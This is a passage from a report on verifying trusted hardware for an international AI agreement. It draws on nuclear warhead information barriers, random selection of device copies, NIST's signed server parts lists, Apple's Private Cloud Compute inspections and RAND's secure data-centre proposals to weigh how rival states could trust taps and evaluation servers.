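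When the outputs differ, the comparison doesn't show which device is wrong, and each side will blame the other's device. A third device can settle the dispute only if both sides accept that its maker is independent. Comparing outputs also doesn't protect the prover's secrets, or the verifier's device on its way from the factory.

Speed is a problem for more complicated work. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) observe that a trusted factory's chips may be orders of magnitude slower or more expensive than an untrusted factory's best. They propose that a fast untrusted chip do the work and produce a mathematical proof that the answer is correct. A slower trusted chip then checks the proof. Under an AI agreement, each side could check the same proof on a chip made in its own country. Producing such proofs usually takes far more computing than the original task, so this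 would be easier for small calculations than for re-running a large AI model. The fast chip would also have access to the data, so it would need the same confinement as any other untrusted device.

Comparison works best for small devices with exact outputs, such as hash processors. It needs no new international institution, and each state can begin building its own device before the other is ready.

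### A neutral authority

Ilhan and colleagues propose instead that neutral third-party authorities verify chip manufacturing. They also suggest ways of sharing data that would protect commercial secrets, since foundries guard their processes closely. They want to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", in a form that even rival states could use.

A neutral inspector could carry out checks that a rival's inspector would find difficult, such as comparing the layout file at the foundry with a protected copy, watching the finished wafers go to packaging and choosing which chips to send for destructive inspection. These checks would make it harder to alter the files or swap a die. But they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the layout itself, so both sides would still have to review the design separately.

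Ilhan and colleagues would give the strongest assurance to the chips that would do the most damage if subverted. The NSA's three levels follow a similar principle, but the NSA considers the damage to only one country. Two rivals may rank the same chip differently. The hash processor, for example, matters more to the verifier than to the prover, whose own equipment checks everything the tap sends out. The parties could resolve these differences by using the higher of the two rankings. That would put the evaluation computers in the top tier, since the verifier relies on their answers and the prover's secrets pass through them.

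The American experience suggests that setting up such an authority would be slow. Congress ordered new standards in December 2019, but the department didn't issue its instruction on evidence-based assurance until June 2025. The first practices for custom chips followed 14 months later. This was all within one government, which could overrule its own agencies and grant waivers. Rival states would also have to agree on who runs the authority and let it into factories that now admit only cleared staff. They should start with the small devices that each can make separately, and use the authority only for chips that at least one of them can't make at home.

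### Which devices could older plants make?

A network tap needs much simpler chips than an AI model does. The table gives a rough judgement for each type of device.

| Device | Main task | Could an older domestic plant make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | Produce values that neither side can predict | Yes |
| Power or temperature sensor | Record slow measurements | Yes |
| Hash processor at the outer boundary | Hash about 100 gigabits per second | Probably |
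| Supervising computer | Pass on inputs and compare outputs | Yes, if it can work slowly |
| Fast optical transceiver | Turn light into electrical bits | Doubtful at current speeds |
| AI chip for re-running models | Repeat large calculations | Not at a useful speed |

The hash processor is the most important borderline case. SHA-256, a common hash function, takes 64 steps to process 512 bits. A circuit that completes one step per clock cycle at 500 megahertz, a realistic speed for a 90-nanometre chip, can hash 4 gigabits per second. The tap hashes its packets in groups, so 25 of these circuits could keep up with a 100-gigabit link by working in parallel. At roughly 20,000 gates each, they would fit in a few square millimetres, and a laboratory could photograph a sample chip that small under an electron microscope within days.

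The US and China should both be able to manufacture at this size. Several accredited American suppliers offered 90-nanometre processes in 2017. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 28-nanometre chips commercially for about a decade. US restrictions in 2022 on sharing chipmaking expertise with China targeted processes below 14 nanometres and largely exempted older ones. Chinese plants also use imported machines and design software, so a Chinese verifier would have to make the same judgement about foreign tools as an American one. A state without a foundry would have to rely on an ally's, or order from two countries that are unlikely to conspire.

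The parties would be better off choosing a process between 65 and 90 nanometres, even if both could make smaller circuits, because larger circuits are easier to inspect. Using older chips in the supervising computers would slow audits, but the verifier can probably tolerate that.

The transceivers remain the weak point. One option is to replace a fast link with several slower ones. Some of the first 100-gigabit links, introduced around 2010, used ten channels of 10 gigabits each, a speed that 90-nanometre chips can handle. The prover would have to change the equipment at both ends of each link. That might be practical at the outer boundary, where there are few links, but not on the much busier connections between AI servers.

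## Equipment for nuclear arms control: building a device both sides will accept

To inspect a nuclear warhead, two rival states would have to share one device that both trust, because no state wants a rival's detector to record the radiation from its weapons. In a data centre, by contrast, each side can install its own hash processor and the two can compare outputs. American engineers have worked on shared devices for inspecting warheads since the late 1980s, but no two rival states have yet used one to confirm that a warhead is real.

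### What the detector must confirm and conceal

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt mainly with missiles and bombers rather than the warheads they carry. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was partly because nobody could check a warhead directly without exposing secrets about its design. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. If a future treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to know that the warheads handed over were real, since a state could otherwise submit fakes and keep its weapons.

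A warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons in a pattern that depends on its materials, mass and shape. The pattern identifies the weapon but also reveals much of its design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a closed system that takes the full measurement and shows only pass or fail.

The inspectors then have to trust the barrier. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser says that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light". A machine built by the rival could instead store or transmit the secret readings.

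A barrier can judge the object in two ways. An attribute system checks a list of properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) points out that the list may itself reveal secrets, and that a clever fake could have every property on it. A template system compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a missile on active duty. A template system is harder to fool, but it requires storing the reference measurement, which is also secret.

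### Authentication and certification

Arms-control specialists call the prover the host and the verifier the monitor, and they have a word for each side's checks on the equipment. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines certification as the process by which the prover becomes confident that a device is safe to use in its facility and won't reveal protected information. Authentication is the process by which the verifier becomes confident that the device gives correct and complete readings. (In ordinary computing, authentication usually means checking somebody's identity.)

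MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), three Los Alamos scientists, write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the prover demands total confidence, while the verifier requires only "appropriate" confidence. But either side can veto the design, so it has to satisfy both.

Some of the checks are ordinary engineering. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) proposes that the prover test the device for stray radio signals, sounds and signals on its cables. The prover also has to look for subtler leaks, such as a short counting time, from which the verifier can infer that the object is strongly radioactive.

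The verifier's main fear is what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment work correctly during tests and give false results in use. He warns that performance testing will not find one.

Suppose the verifier builds a detector, checks it and delivers it to the prover, which inspects it alone for a week and finds no hidden transmitter. The prover is now satisfied, but it has had time to install a hidden switch, so the verifier can no longer put much trust in its own check. If the verifier takes the detector back to check it again, the prover has to worry about a transmitter again. Whichever side last has the device alone could have tampered with it, so both sides want to have it last, as MacArthur and colleagues observe.

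The verifier would most like to examine the detector just after it has measured a warhead, but by then it may contain secret readings, so the prover won't let it leave. Tolk accepts that the verifier can't take a device away for laboratory tests once it has measured a sensitive item.

### Who should supply the device?

If the prover builds the detector, certification is fairly easy, but the verifier has to check its rival's electronics for a hidden switch. If the verifier builds it, authentication is easy, but the prover has to check whether it leaks secrets.

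Buying the equipment from a shop doesn't avoid the problem. Brotz counts a device as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, so a commercial detector that the prover has kept in storage counts as supplied by the prover. Tolk recommends anonymous purchases ("blind buys") so that an adversary doesn't know which items to alter. He would buy compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code) the same way. He would also buy enough critical chips at the start to last for the whole inspection regime, preferably from one production lot to make inspection simpler.

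A blind buy mainly reassures the buyer, because the other side can't easily confirm that the seller didn't know who was buying. Buying from a single lot also means that every device could have the same fault.

The parties could share the work instead. Brotz mentions a device that both sides assemble together just before use, with each supplying some of the components. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, also from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes supplying the hardware and firmware separately. The supplier of the hardware would then have less control over what runs on it.

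MacArthur and colleagues prefer full joint development. Engineers from both countries draw up the design, and each side keeps an identical copy, so both know what the device can and can't do. The design contains no secret keys and no sealed "black boxes" from either side. MacArthur's group calls joint development potentially very effective, but by 2012 engineers had only partly tested it.

Even after agreeing on a joint design, the two sides need to check that the finished device matches it. Brotz wants checks at every step, starting from an agreed list of functions. Engineers compare the circuit diagram with the list, the board layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. At each step they look for missing or extra functions. Once they have approved a piece of firmware, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit. Most other comparisons need judgement, and Brotz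 says many of the tools for them are still experimental or don't exist.

He suggests testing such tools blind, with one organisation altering designs and another trying to find the changes. Puschner and colleagues later ran a similar test on chip layouts, and their results show how useful such tests can be.

### Random selection among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues get around the problem of last possession by making several copies of the device:

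1. The parties develop the device together.
2. The prover certifies several finished copies.
3. The verifier picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The parties store the rest as spares under a joint seal.
4. In its own laboratory, the verifier takes its copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together at the prover's site.
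6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The verifier is never alone with the copy chosen to measure the warhead, so the prover's certification remains valid. The prover could have tampered with all the copies, but it didn't know which one would go to the verifier's laboratory. If it put a hidden switch in every copy, the verifier could find the one in the laboratory copy. If it altered only some, it has to hope that an altered copy is used on the warhead and an unaltered one goes to the laboratory.

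The roles can also be reversed. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the verifier supplies *n* copies, the prover may take apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That is the chance that, if two copies are altered, both are left intact. If only one of the ten is altered, the chance rises to 20%, and a dishonest verifier might need only one hidden transmitter.

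Random selection can't catch a hidden function in a design that both sides approved, because a copy with that function will match the design. It also fails if every copy contains the same corrupted chip and the laboratory can't detect the corruption. The laboratory might miss a trojan that changes only the doping of a few transistors, for example.

The comparison is useful only if the copies stay identical. If the prover swaps the verifier's copy for a clean one in transit, the laboratory will examine the wrong device. If the prover alters the other copy before the measurement, the laboratory's findings will no longer apply to it. All the copies, including the spares, therefore need guards or seals from the moment of selection. MacArthur and colleagues describe selection as only a small part of the work and warn that the process can be "cumbersome and expensive".

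### Thirty years of prototypes

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, compare the electronics in the main systems. They were arguing for their own simpler design, but the list of parts supports their complaint that most of the prototypes were too complicated.

| System | Method | Processors | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
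| CIVET | Attributes | Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom |
| AMS/IB (Trilateral Initiative) | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows |
| Next-generation AMS | Attributes | PC processor, with a small Intel 8051-type chip as the barrier | Windows XP and custom |
| TRIS | Template | 586-class PC processor | DOS and custom |
| UK-Norway | Attributes | 8-bit microcontroller at 16 MHz | Custom, open source |
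| IBX | Template | Two-core-type chip with an FPGA, at 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Template | MOS 6502 at 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM and custom |

Engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing CIVET, one of the first information barriers, in the late 1980s. It ran without a general-purpose operating system, so the verifier had less software to check. But the verifier also had to authenticate the commercial hardware that digitised the detector's signals.

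To support the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB), which measured six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined the results and interacted with the user, so a verifier would have had to authenticate all five. The next version used one computer for the measurements and a very simple chip for the information barrier, but the computer ran Windows XP, whose source code belongs to Microsoft. Researchers proposed a third generation but never built a prototype.

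Sandia's TRIS used a cheaper detector and compared the object with a template, which cut the measurement from hours to minutes. It kept two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure, one on the secret side of the barrier and one on the open side. In early versions, the commercial instrument that sorted the gamma rays by energy sat outside the enclosure. Later versions did the sorting on an FPGA inside the enclosure, which protected it better but gave the verifier a complicated chip to check.

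The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop an information barrier together. Their first prototype could confirm the presence of cobalt-60, a safe stand-in for weapon material. They designed the second to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The partners published the circuit diagrams and software, which lets anyone study the design but doesn't prove that the microcontroller in a particular device is genuine. Britain and Norway are also allies, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what rivals would accept.

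In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (2016), Brotz, Hymel and colleagues expect the processor to be the hardest part of arms control equipment to verify, because it is likely to be the most complex. A general-purpose processor can do many things that the measurement doesn't require, and the verifier has to worry about all of them.

### A detector with a 1970s processor

Glaser's group built the IBX in 2015 from a modern circuit board with few extra components. Its software was open source, but parts of the hardware design were proprietary. For the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors.

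They argue that the chip can be trusted because it is so slow and simple that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be very difficult. They also consider it implausible that somebody in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a treaty device that nobody had yet designed.

In the IBX II, a crystal flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and a sensor turns each flash into an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. An added card converts the height into a number. After 262,144 pulses, the computer sorts the counts into 12 energy bands and calculates how far they differ from the template:

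χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

Here *Mᵢ* is the count in band *i* for the object and *Tᵢ* is the count for the template. The object passes if the total is below a limit the parties have agreed on. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device on small laboratory sources, using cobalt-60 as the genuine object and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes. The results are good evidence that an old processor can do the calculation, but they didn't test the device on a warhead or ask an opposing team to try to cheat it.

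The prototype also has the timing leak that Tolk described. It stops after a fixed number of pulses, so a verifier with a stopwatch could estimate how radioactive the warhead is. The designers could fix this by making the device wait until a set time to show the result.

Authenticating the hardware would take more work. The added cards contain a modern power supply and a chip that digitises the pulses, and a verifier would have to check these as well as the 6502. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a modern factory could fit more than a billion transistors into the same area of silicon. The verifier would therefore need to confirm that an old-looking chip was old, or open some samples and compare them with the published photographs. Kütt and Glaser planned to study both approaches, including X-ray microscopy. They were also considering storing the program and the template on punched cards,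 because people can inspect the holes.

### A detector without a processor

Kowitt and colleagues went further and built a barrier from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to handle. It has no software. They argue that inspectors could X-ray the parts, test them on a bench or take them apart. They chose very common parts, so clean examples should be easy to find.

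The equipment fires a pulse of neutrons at the object and measures how long they take to reach a detector on the other side. Slower neutrons arrive later, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular speeds. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, a range where uranium-235 absorbs many of them, and in a separate run counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, where it doesn't. It blocks the rest of the signal and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal, so the prover can concentrate its checks on those.

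In the test, the ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was about six times the measurement uncertainty. However, the neutron generator was unstable, so the team used only data from the two days when it ran steadily for this result. The test objects were also flat plates, which are much simpler than a warhead.

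Because the circuit has no software, engineers have to adjust or rebuild it to measure something new. Kowitt and colleagues concede that somebody could substitute a malicious part during fabrication or shipping. They have not worked out where the parts should come from or how many of them inspectors should destroy. They also have not addressed the detector, power supply, cables or neutron generator, any of which an attacker might alter instead.

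### Did three decades of work fail?

Cankaya bases his advice against jointly trusted processors on this record. He writes that researchers tried for three decades and "failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal ASICs" (chips designed for a single task).

In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (2018), Benz and Tolk counted 30 years of research into equipment that both sides would accept, including the work of two US expert groups that first met in 1999 and 2000. The research hasn't produced an accepted device. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no system had ever satisfied both the prover and the verifier.

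The word "failed" is harder to justify, because governments have never had to decide whether to accept such a device. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of its warheads under an agreement with another state. Negotiators who needed a device urgently might have accepted an imperfect one. On the other hand, Cankaya's exception for minimal ASICs may be too generous. The prototypes in Kütt and Glaser's review relied on general processors, microcontrollers and FPGAs, and no two rivals came to trust any of those chips either.

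Cankaya also quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He links to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), a research paper proposing a new technique. If the quotation comes from there, it describes the situation in 2016, as seen by researchers who were promoting an alternative to electronic barriers.

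Their alternative hides the warhead's design before any electronics can record it. A beam passes through the warhead and then through a foil whose exact composition only the prover knows. The detectors measure radiation from the foil, so the verifier can compare two warheads without being able to work out either design. In a simulation reported by MIT News, two 21-second measurements exposed a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. Vavrek and colleagues later tested the principle with real equipment and distinguished depleted uranium from lead. The foil protects the prover's secret even if the electronics are compromised, but the verifier still has to trust the readings.

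Newer work mostly supports the quotation. Vavrek and colleagues wrote that the absence of backdoors in an electronic barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven", and Kowitt and colleagues say inspectors can't rule out undeclared logic in a modern chip. Areg Danagoulian of MIT worked on both papers as well as the one from 2016, so these aren't independent opinions. But the Princeton group came to a similar view of the existing barriers, and Brotz found that many of the necessary inspection tools were missing.

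In *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) propose a barrier that relies on software, because earlier ones usually needed custom hardware and had little processing power. This could make barriers more practical, but the software still has to run on a chip, which could be compromised during manufacture.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the microscope experiments on altered chips. Puschner and colleagues found every planted change in chips made at 40 nanometres or above, and Kowitt and colleagues had in mind chips with features of about 50 nanometres. Puschner's method can miss some changes, so it doesn't prove that a device is unaltered. But combined with random selection, it would give a verifier much better evidence about a simple chip than the builders of CIVET could have offered.

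Cankaya's advice is therefore sound for AI chips and other complicated processors, but too pessimistic for small chips with published designs, which some parts of a verification system could use.

### Applying the nuclear methods to network taps

Random selection would let the prover inspect the verifier's network taps without getting a chance to alter the ones in use. If the verifier delivers ten identical taps, the prover can take apart several chosen at random and never be alone with the ones that go into the racks. Taps are cheap enough for the parties to destroy a few.

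Used taps are a bigger problem. A tap on a busy link has handled the prover's model weights and customers' data, so the prover would have the same reason to keep it as a country has to keep a detector that has measured its warhead. The verifier might have to examine used taps inside the data centre, with whatever laboratory equipment the prover allowed in. The designers could help by leaving out any memory that keeps traffic data after the power goes off, although the prover would still need to confirm that they had done so.

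The nuclear rule against secret keys also conflicts with plans for taps that sign their reports. Without the key, the prover can recompute a report's hashes but not its signature, and some signature methods leave room for a hidden message. The parties should choose a method that allows only one valid signature for each report. The prover could then check the signature with the public key and know that it contained no hidden message.

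Old processors are far too slow for the tap. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes per second, while the 6502 in the Apple IIe runs at only a million clock cycles per second. But a 6502 could easily read a temperature sensor or a power meter, and an analogue circuit could trigger an alarm when it detected a suspicious radio signal. These devices would be good candidates for a first joint project because both sides could take samples apart and understand everything they found.

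## Tracking a computer from factory to data centre: NIST's guide and Apple's servers

The evaluation computers in an AI agreement would be far more complicated than a detector with a 1970s processor. They would probably be servers with parts from many companies, and nobody could examine every chip in one down to the transistors. Commercial buyers have the same problem, and two existing designs help with it. In a prototype from NIST, the buyer compares a server with a list of parts that the manufacturer signed at the factory. Apple photographs the components of its own AI servers before sealing them, then checks the servers again at the data centre before they handle anyone's data. Both designs can catch tampering on the way from the factory. But each relies on a company to keep honest records, and a rival government might order that company to falsify them.

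### A parts list signed at the factory

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes the prototype, which NIST built with Dell, HP, Intel, other companies and the NSA. One of the machines was a Dell PowerEdge R650 server. After workers assemble an R650, Dell collects details of its components. A small management computer inside the server creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware. Dell then signs a certificate that lists the components and identifies the key, and the server carries this certificate.

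The certificate also identifies a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signs statements about the machine. The TPM's manufacturer normally creates its main key, so a buyer depends on that company as well as on Dell.

When the server arrives, the buyer should keep it on an isolated network. NIST's team started the R650 from their own copy of an operating system and ran Dell's checking program, which works in four steps:

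1. It confirms that the signature on the certificate is valid and traces back to Dell.
2. It sends the management computer a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer.
3. It asks the server which components it contains.
4. It compares the answer with the certificate, including the identities of the management computer and the TPM.

If either of the first two steps fails, the program stops without checking the components. A lookalike server with a copied certificate would fail at the second step, unless somebody with physical access had extracted the key from the real server. If a listed part is missing or different, the program reports a mismatch and logs the expected and actual components. The check needs no internet connection, so inspectors could run it inside an isolated evaluation room. Hewlett Packard Enterprise publishes the source code of its equivalent program,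 which both sides of an agreement could study.

The buyer can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use. NIST's team set this up on laptops, where management software ran the check and alerted an administrator if it failed. For servers in use, the team mostly monitored firmware. It also attached three Seagate hard drives that hold their own keys. Each drive proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge, then returns a signed fingerprint of its firmware.

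The tests of swapped components were fairly easy. In one, the team gave the checking program a parts list from a different laptop. In another, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine. The program caught both, so it raises an alarm when the lists differ, but an attacker would try to make them match. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker.

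### Parts that the check can't see

Most components in a server don't have keys like those in the Seagate drives. A memory module just reports its manufacturer, model and serial number, and an altered module could report the same details as the genuine one. Diamond and colleagues hope to close this gap with a newer standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model, which would let the server communicate securely with its components. They also mention a lighter scheme for components too simple to have a full hardware root of trust, the protected base that a device's other security checks rely on.

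Intel's checking program covers the processor, motherboard, memory, drives, power supplies and a few other items, but a server also contains connectors, voltage regulators and hundreds of smaller parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* notes that analogue chips, sensors and discrete components have no built-in identity and need external tags. This is awkward for Cankaya's design, which uses optical splitters and other analogue parts because they are simple enough for inspectors to understand. A splitter is also too simple to hold a key that inspectors could use to check that it is the original.

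The program would also miss an extra part that doesn't respond to it. The Moscow implants, which were hidden in a metal bar, would not have appeared in an electronic inventory. NIST's team excluded any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, so a buyer worried about implants would also need photographs or X-rays.

The check also can't detect tampering that predates the certificate. If somebody altered the motherboard before final assembly, Dell would sign a list that included the altered board, and the server would pass every later check.

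### Repairs and replacement parts

Boyens, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in the guide's executive summary, define a device as having integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was authorised and expected. An honest repair therefore has to go on record, or the next check will fail. NIST's team worked with three methods:

- *The owner signs.* The organisation that owns the computer issues a "delta certificate", which lists the change and refers back to the manufacturer's original. Successive delta certificates form a history of the machine's repairs.
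- *Intel signs.* The owner uploads the new configuration to Intel, which issues new records.
- *Dell signs.* A Dell technician generates a new parts list on site with special tools, and Dell signs it.

Delta certificates would be the most useful for an agreement because they preserve the original list and every later change. The agreement should require both sides to sign the certificate for every repair, because a prover able to sign alone could replace a part with an altered one and authorise its own tampering. The parties should also keep the old part at the site under joint seal, since it may contain the prover's secrets and could be evidence in a later dispute.

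Urgent repairs are especially risky. Diamond and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that needs replacement servers in a hurry. Its staff install them at night and on weekends with help from the reseller's technicians. Two weeks of tests confirm that the new servers are 25% slower than the old ones, and the security department finds them contacting unfamiliar addresses abroad. The servers turn out to contain counterfeit parts and malware. An evaluation centre could avoid such a rush by keeping spares that both sides have already checked.

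### Photographs, a tamper switch and a late certificate

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, describes servers that run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might get physical access to a server and defeat some of its hardware protections. It therefore protects the hardware in stages:

1. At the factory, staff make an inventory of the server's components and take high-resolution images of them.
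2. They seal the server and activate a tamper switch.
3. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server again, using data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which a protected part of its main chip holds.

Apple's devices won't send data to a server without a valid certificate, so an Apple server can't do its job until it has passed the arrival check. This makes the check harder to skip than Dell's. A Dell server leaves the factory with its certificate, so a careless buyer could put an altered server into use without checking it.

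The images can also reveal an extra component on a circuit board that never responds to software, which NIST's method can miss. They wouldn't reveal a trojan inside a chip, or a problem that was already there when Apple took the pictures and that nobody recognised.

Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit that Apple commissioned, describes how Apple issues the certificates. A single ceremony can cover thousands of servers and requires people from three separate Apple teams. Each server has to pass five checks. A program does most of the work in the same way every time, and auditors can re-run any check on a single server. The ceremony also includes a check that the offline signing equipment hasn't issued any certificates on other occasions. Apple's rules require a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life.

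The auditors concluded with "reasonable assurance" that these controls worked effectively from May 2025 to April 2026. Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about the year to July 2025. But the auditors warn that such controls have inherent limits. Their examples include persistent attackers with advanced technical means and flaws that a manufacturer designed into a component. A government trying to defeat an AI agreement could use both.

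Some of the servers are in buildings that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and the audit didn't cover physical security there. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. It expects them to keep camera recordings of the entrances to server areas for 90 days. That would be much too short for a verifier, given that the Soviets' typewriter operation in Moscow ran for about eight years.

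Apple also tries to limit the damage from a few altered servers that escape detection, an approach it calls target diffusion. It strips identifying details from each request, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. The user's device encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. Somebody who controlled one altered server would see a small share of requests, but couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

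The parties to an AI agreement could do something similar in an evaluation centre with spare machines by drawing lots to decide which computers handle each audit. A prover that had corrupted one machine couldn't be sure that machine would receive the incriminating data. Random assignment wouldn't protect a network tap, because the prover knows which link each tap monitors and can choose what to send over it.

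### What outsiders can confirm for themselves

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists what the company has opened to outside researchers. They can download each software release and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. They can also read the source code of some important components, and check that Apple hasn't removed or rewritten entries in its public log of releases. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws they find. User devices only send data to a server if its signed statement about its software matches a release in the log.

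All this openness concerns software. Researchers can't use these tools to open a working server or compare it with the factory photographs, so they have to trust Apple, the outside observer and the auditors about the hardware. In its announcement, Apple doesn't name the observer or say whether the observer can stop a certificate from being issued. Ernst & Young intends its report only for Apple, members of Apple's research device programme and business customers, and a notice at the front states that nobody else may rely on it. Auditors often restrict their reports in this way, but a verifier would need evidence it was entitled to rely on.

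The software evidence has the usual weakness of attestation, since an altered chip could sign a false statement that matched the public log.

Apple has since taken a step towards relying less on any one manufacturer. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google's data centres, with chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, and can add entries but not change old ones. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data has to start from hardware made by at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

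A single corrupt vendor would then find it much harder to vouch for an altered server. But Nvidia, Intel and Google are all American, so a Chinese prover would still worry that one government could give orders to all three.

### RAND's secure data centres

RAND's study *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running AI models that the most capable states want to steal. Engineers would divide each site into strictly separate compartments and connect some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. They would keep critical components as simple as possible and check their behaviour with mathematical proofs. Connections to the outside would be limited, the software would stay fixed and few people would have physical access. RAND thinks operators could build such sites today with proven technology.

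RAND's summary of the study does not cover how to buy, deliver or install the equipment. One-way links and restricted access would help protect an evaluation centre once it was running, but the parties would need separate rules for everything before then.

The March 2026 first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) gives more detail on purchasing for sites at the same level of security. An operator would rank its components by how critical they are, keep lists of approved manufacturers and use several suppliers where feasible. Suppliers would have to impose the same requirements on their subcontractors. The operator would also physically inspect components and test them for signs of counterfeiting and tampering.

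Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and advise them to approach chip manufacturers early because new security features take years to develop. They also warn that manufacturers of commercial AI chips don't count physical attacks among the threats they design against.

The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people and a budget of up to $1 billion, but it is written for an operator who wants the site to be secure. Under an AI agreement, the operator may itself attack the verifier's equipment, with help from the local government.

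### When a government and its companies collude

Suppose an American verifier installs an American server in a Chinese data centre. The verifier can reasonably trust the manufacturer's signature, but not the customs officers, building staff or repair firms who handle the server in China.

The NIST method offers the prover almost no protection, because the American manufacturer could hide something in the server and then sign a parts list that matched. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this kind of attack the more serious threat from a state. In such an attack, a backdoor enters at the design, packaging or foundry stage and spreads across a whole production run.

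The method works better for the verifier, provided that its own inspectors run the checks. If Chinese technicians ran them, they could report a pass whatever the result, or connect the checking program to an untouched server somewhere else. Under an agreement, the main steps in the two designs would depend on these parties:

| Step | Who must be honest | If that party serves the adversary |
|---|---|---|
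| Signed parts list (NIST) | Manufacturer and certificate issuer | They can sign a list that includes altered parts |
| Electronic check on arrival or in use (NIST) | Whoever runs the check | They can report a false pass |
| Delta certificate after a repair (NIST) | Owner of the server | The owner can authorise its own tampering |
| Images before sealing (Apple) | Whoever takes and stores the images | They can replace the images with false ones |
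| Tamper switch (Apple) | Manufacturer | It can supply a switch that it knows how to bypass |
| Certificate after three teams agree (Apple) | The company that employs all three teams | It can order all three to approve an altered server |

Apple's system depends on Apple's honesty at nearly every stage, since the company designs the chips, runs the checks and issues the certificates. Tom's Hardware reports in *Apple's Houston-built AI servers are now shipping, according to CEO Tim Cook* that Apple now makes some of these servers in Texas, after years of having its servers built abroad. The move may reassure American customers, but the system still depends on Apple, so a rival government has no more reason to trust it than before. The same is true of an accredited American foundry.

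Recording a server's parts before sealing it and rechecking them on arrival can still work despite collusion, because two rival countries can do both jobs together. Inspectors from each country would photograph every circuit board at the factory with their own cameras and take their copies home, so neither government could falsify the other's pictures. When the server arrived, they would open it together, photograph it again and compare the results. They could then reseal it together and repeat the comparison after every repair.

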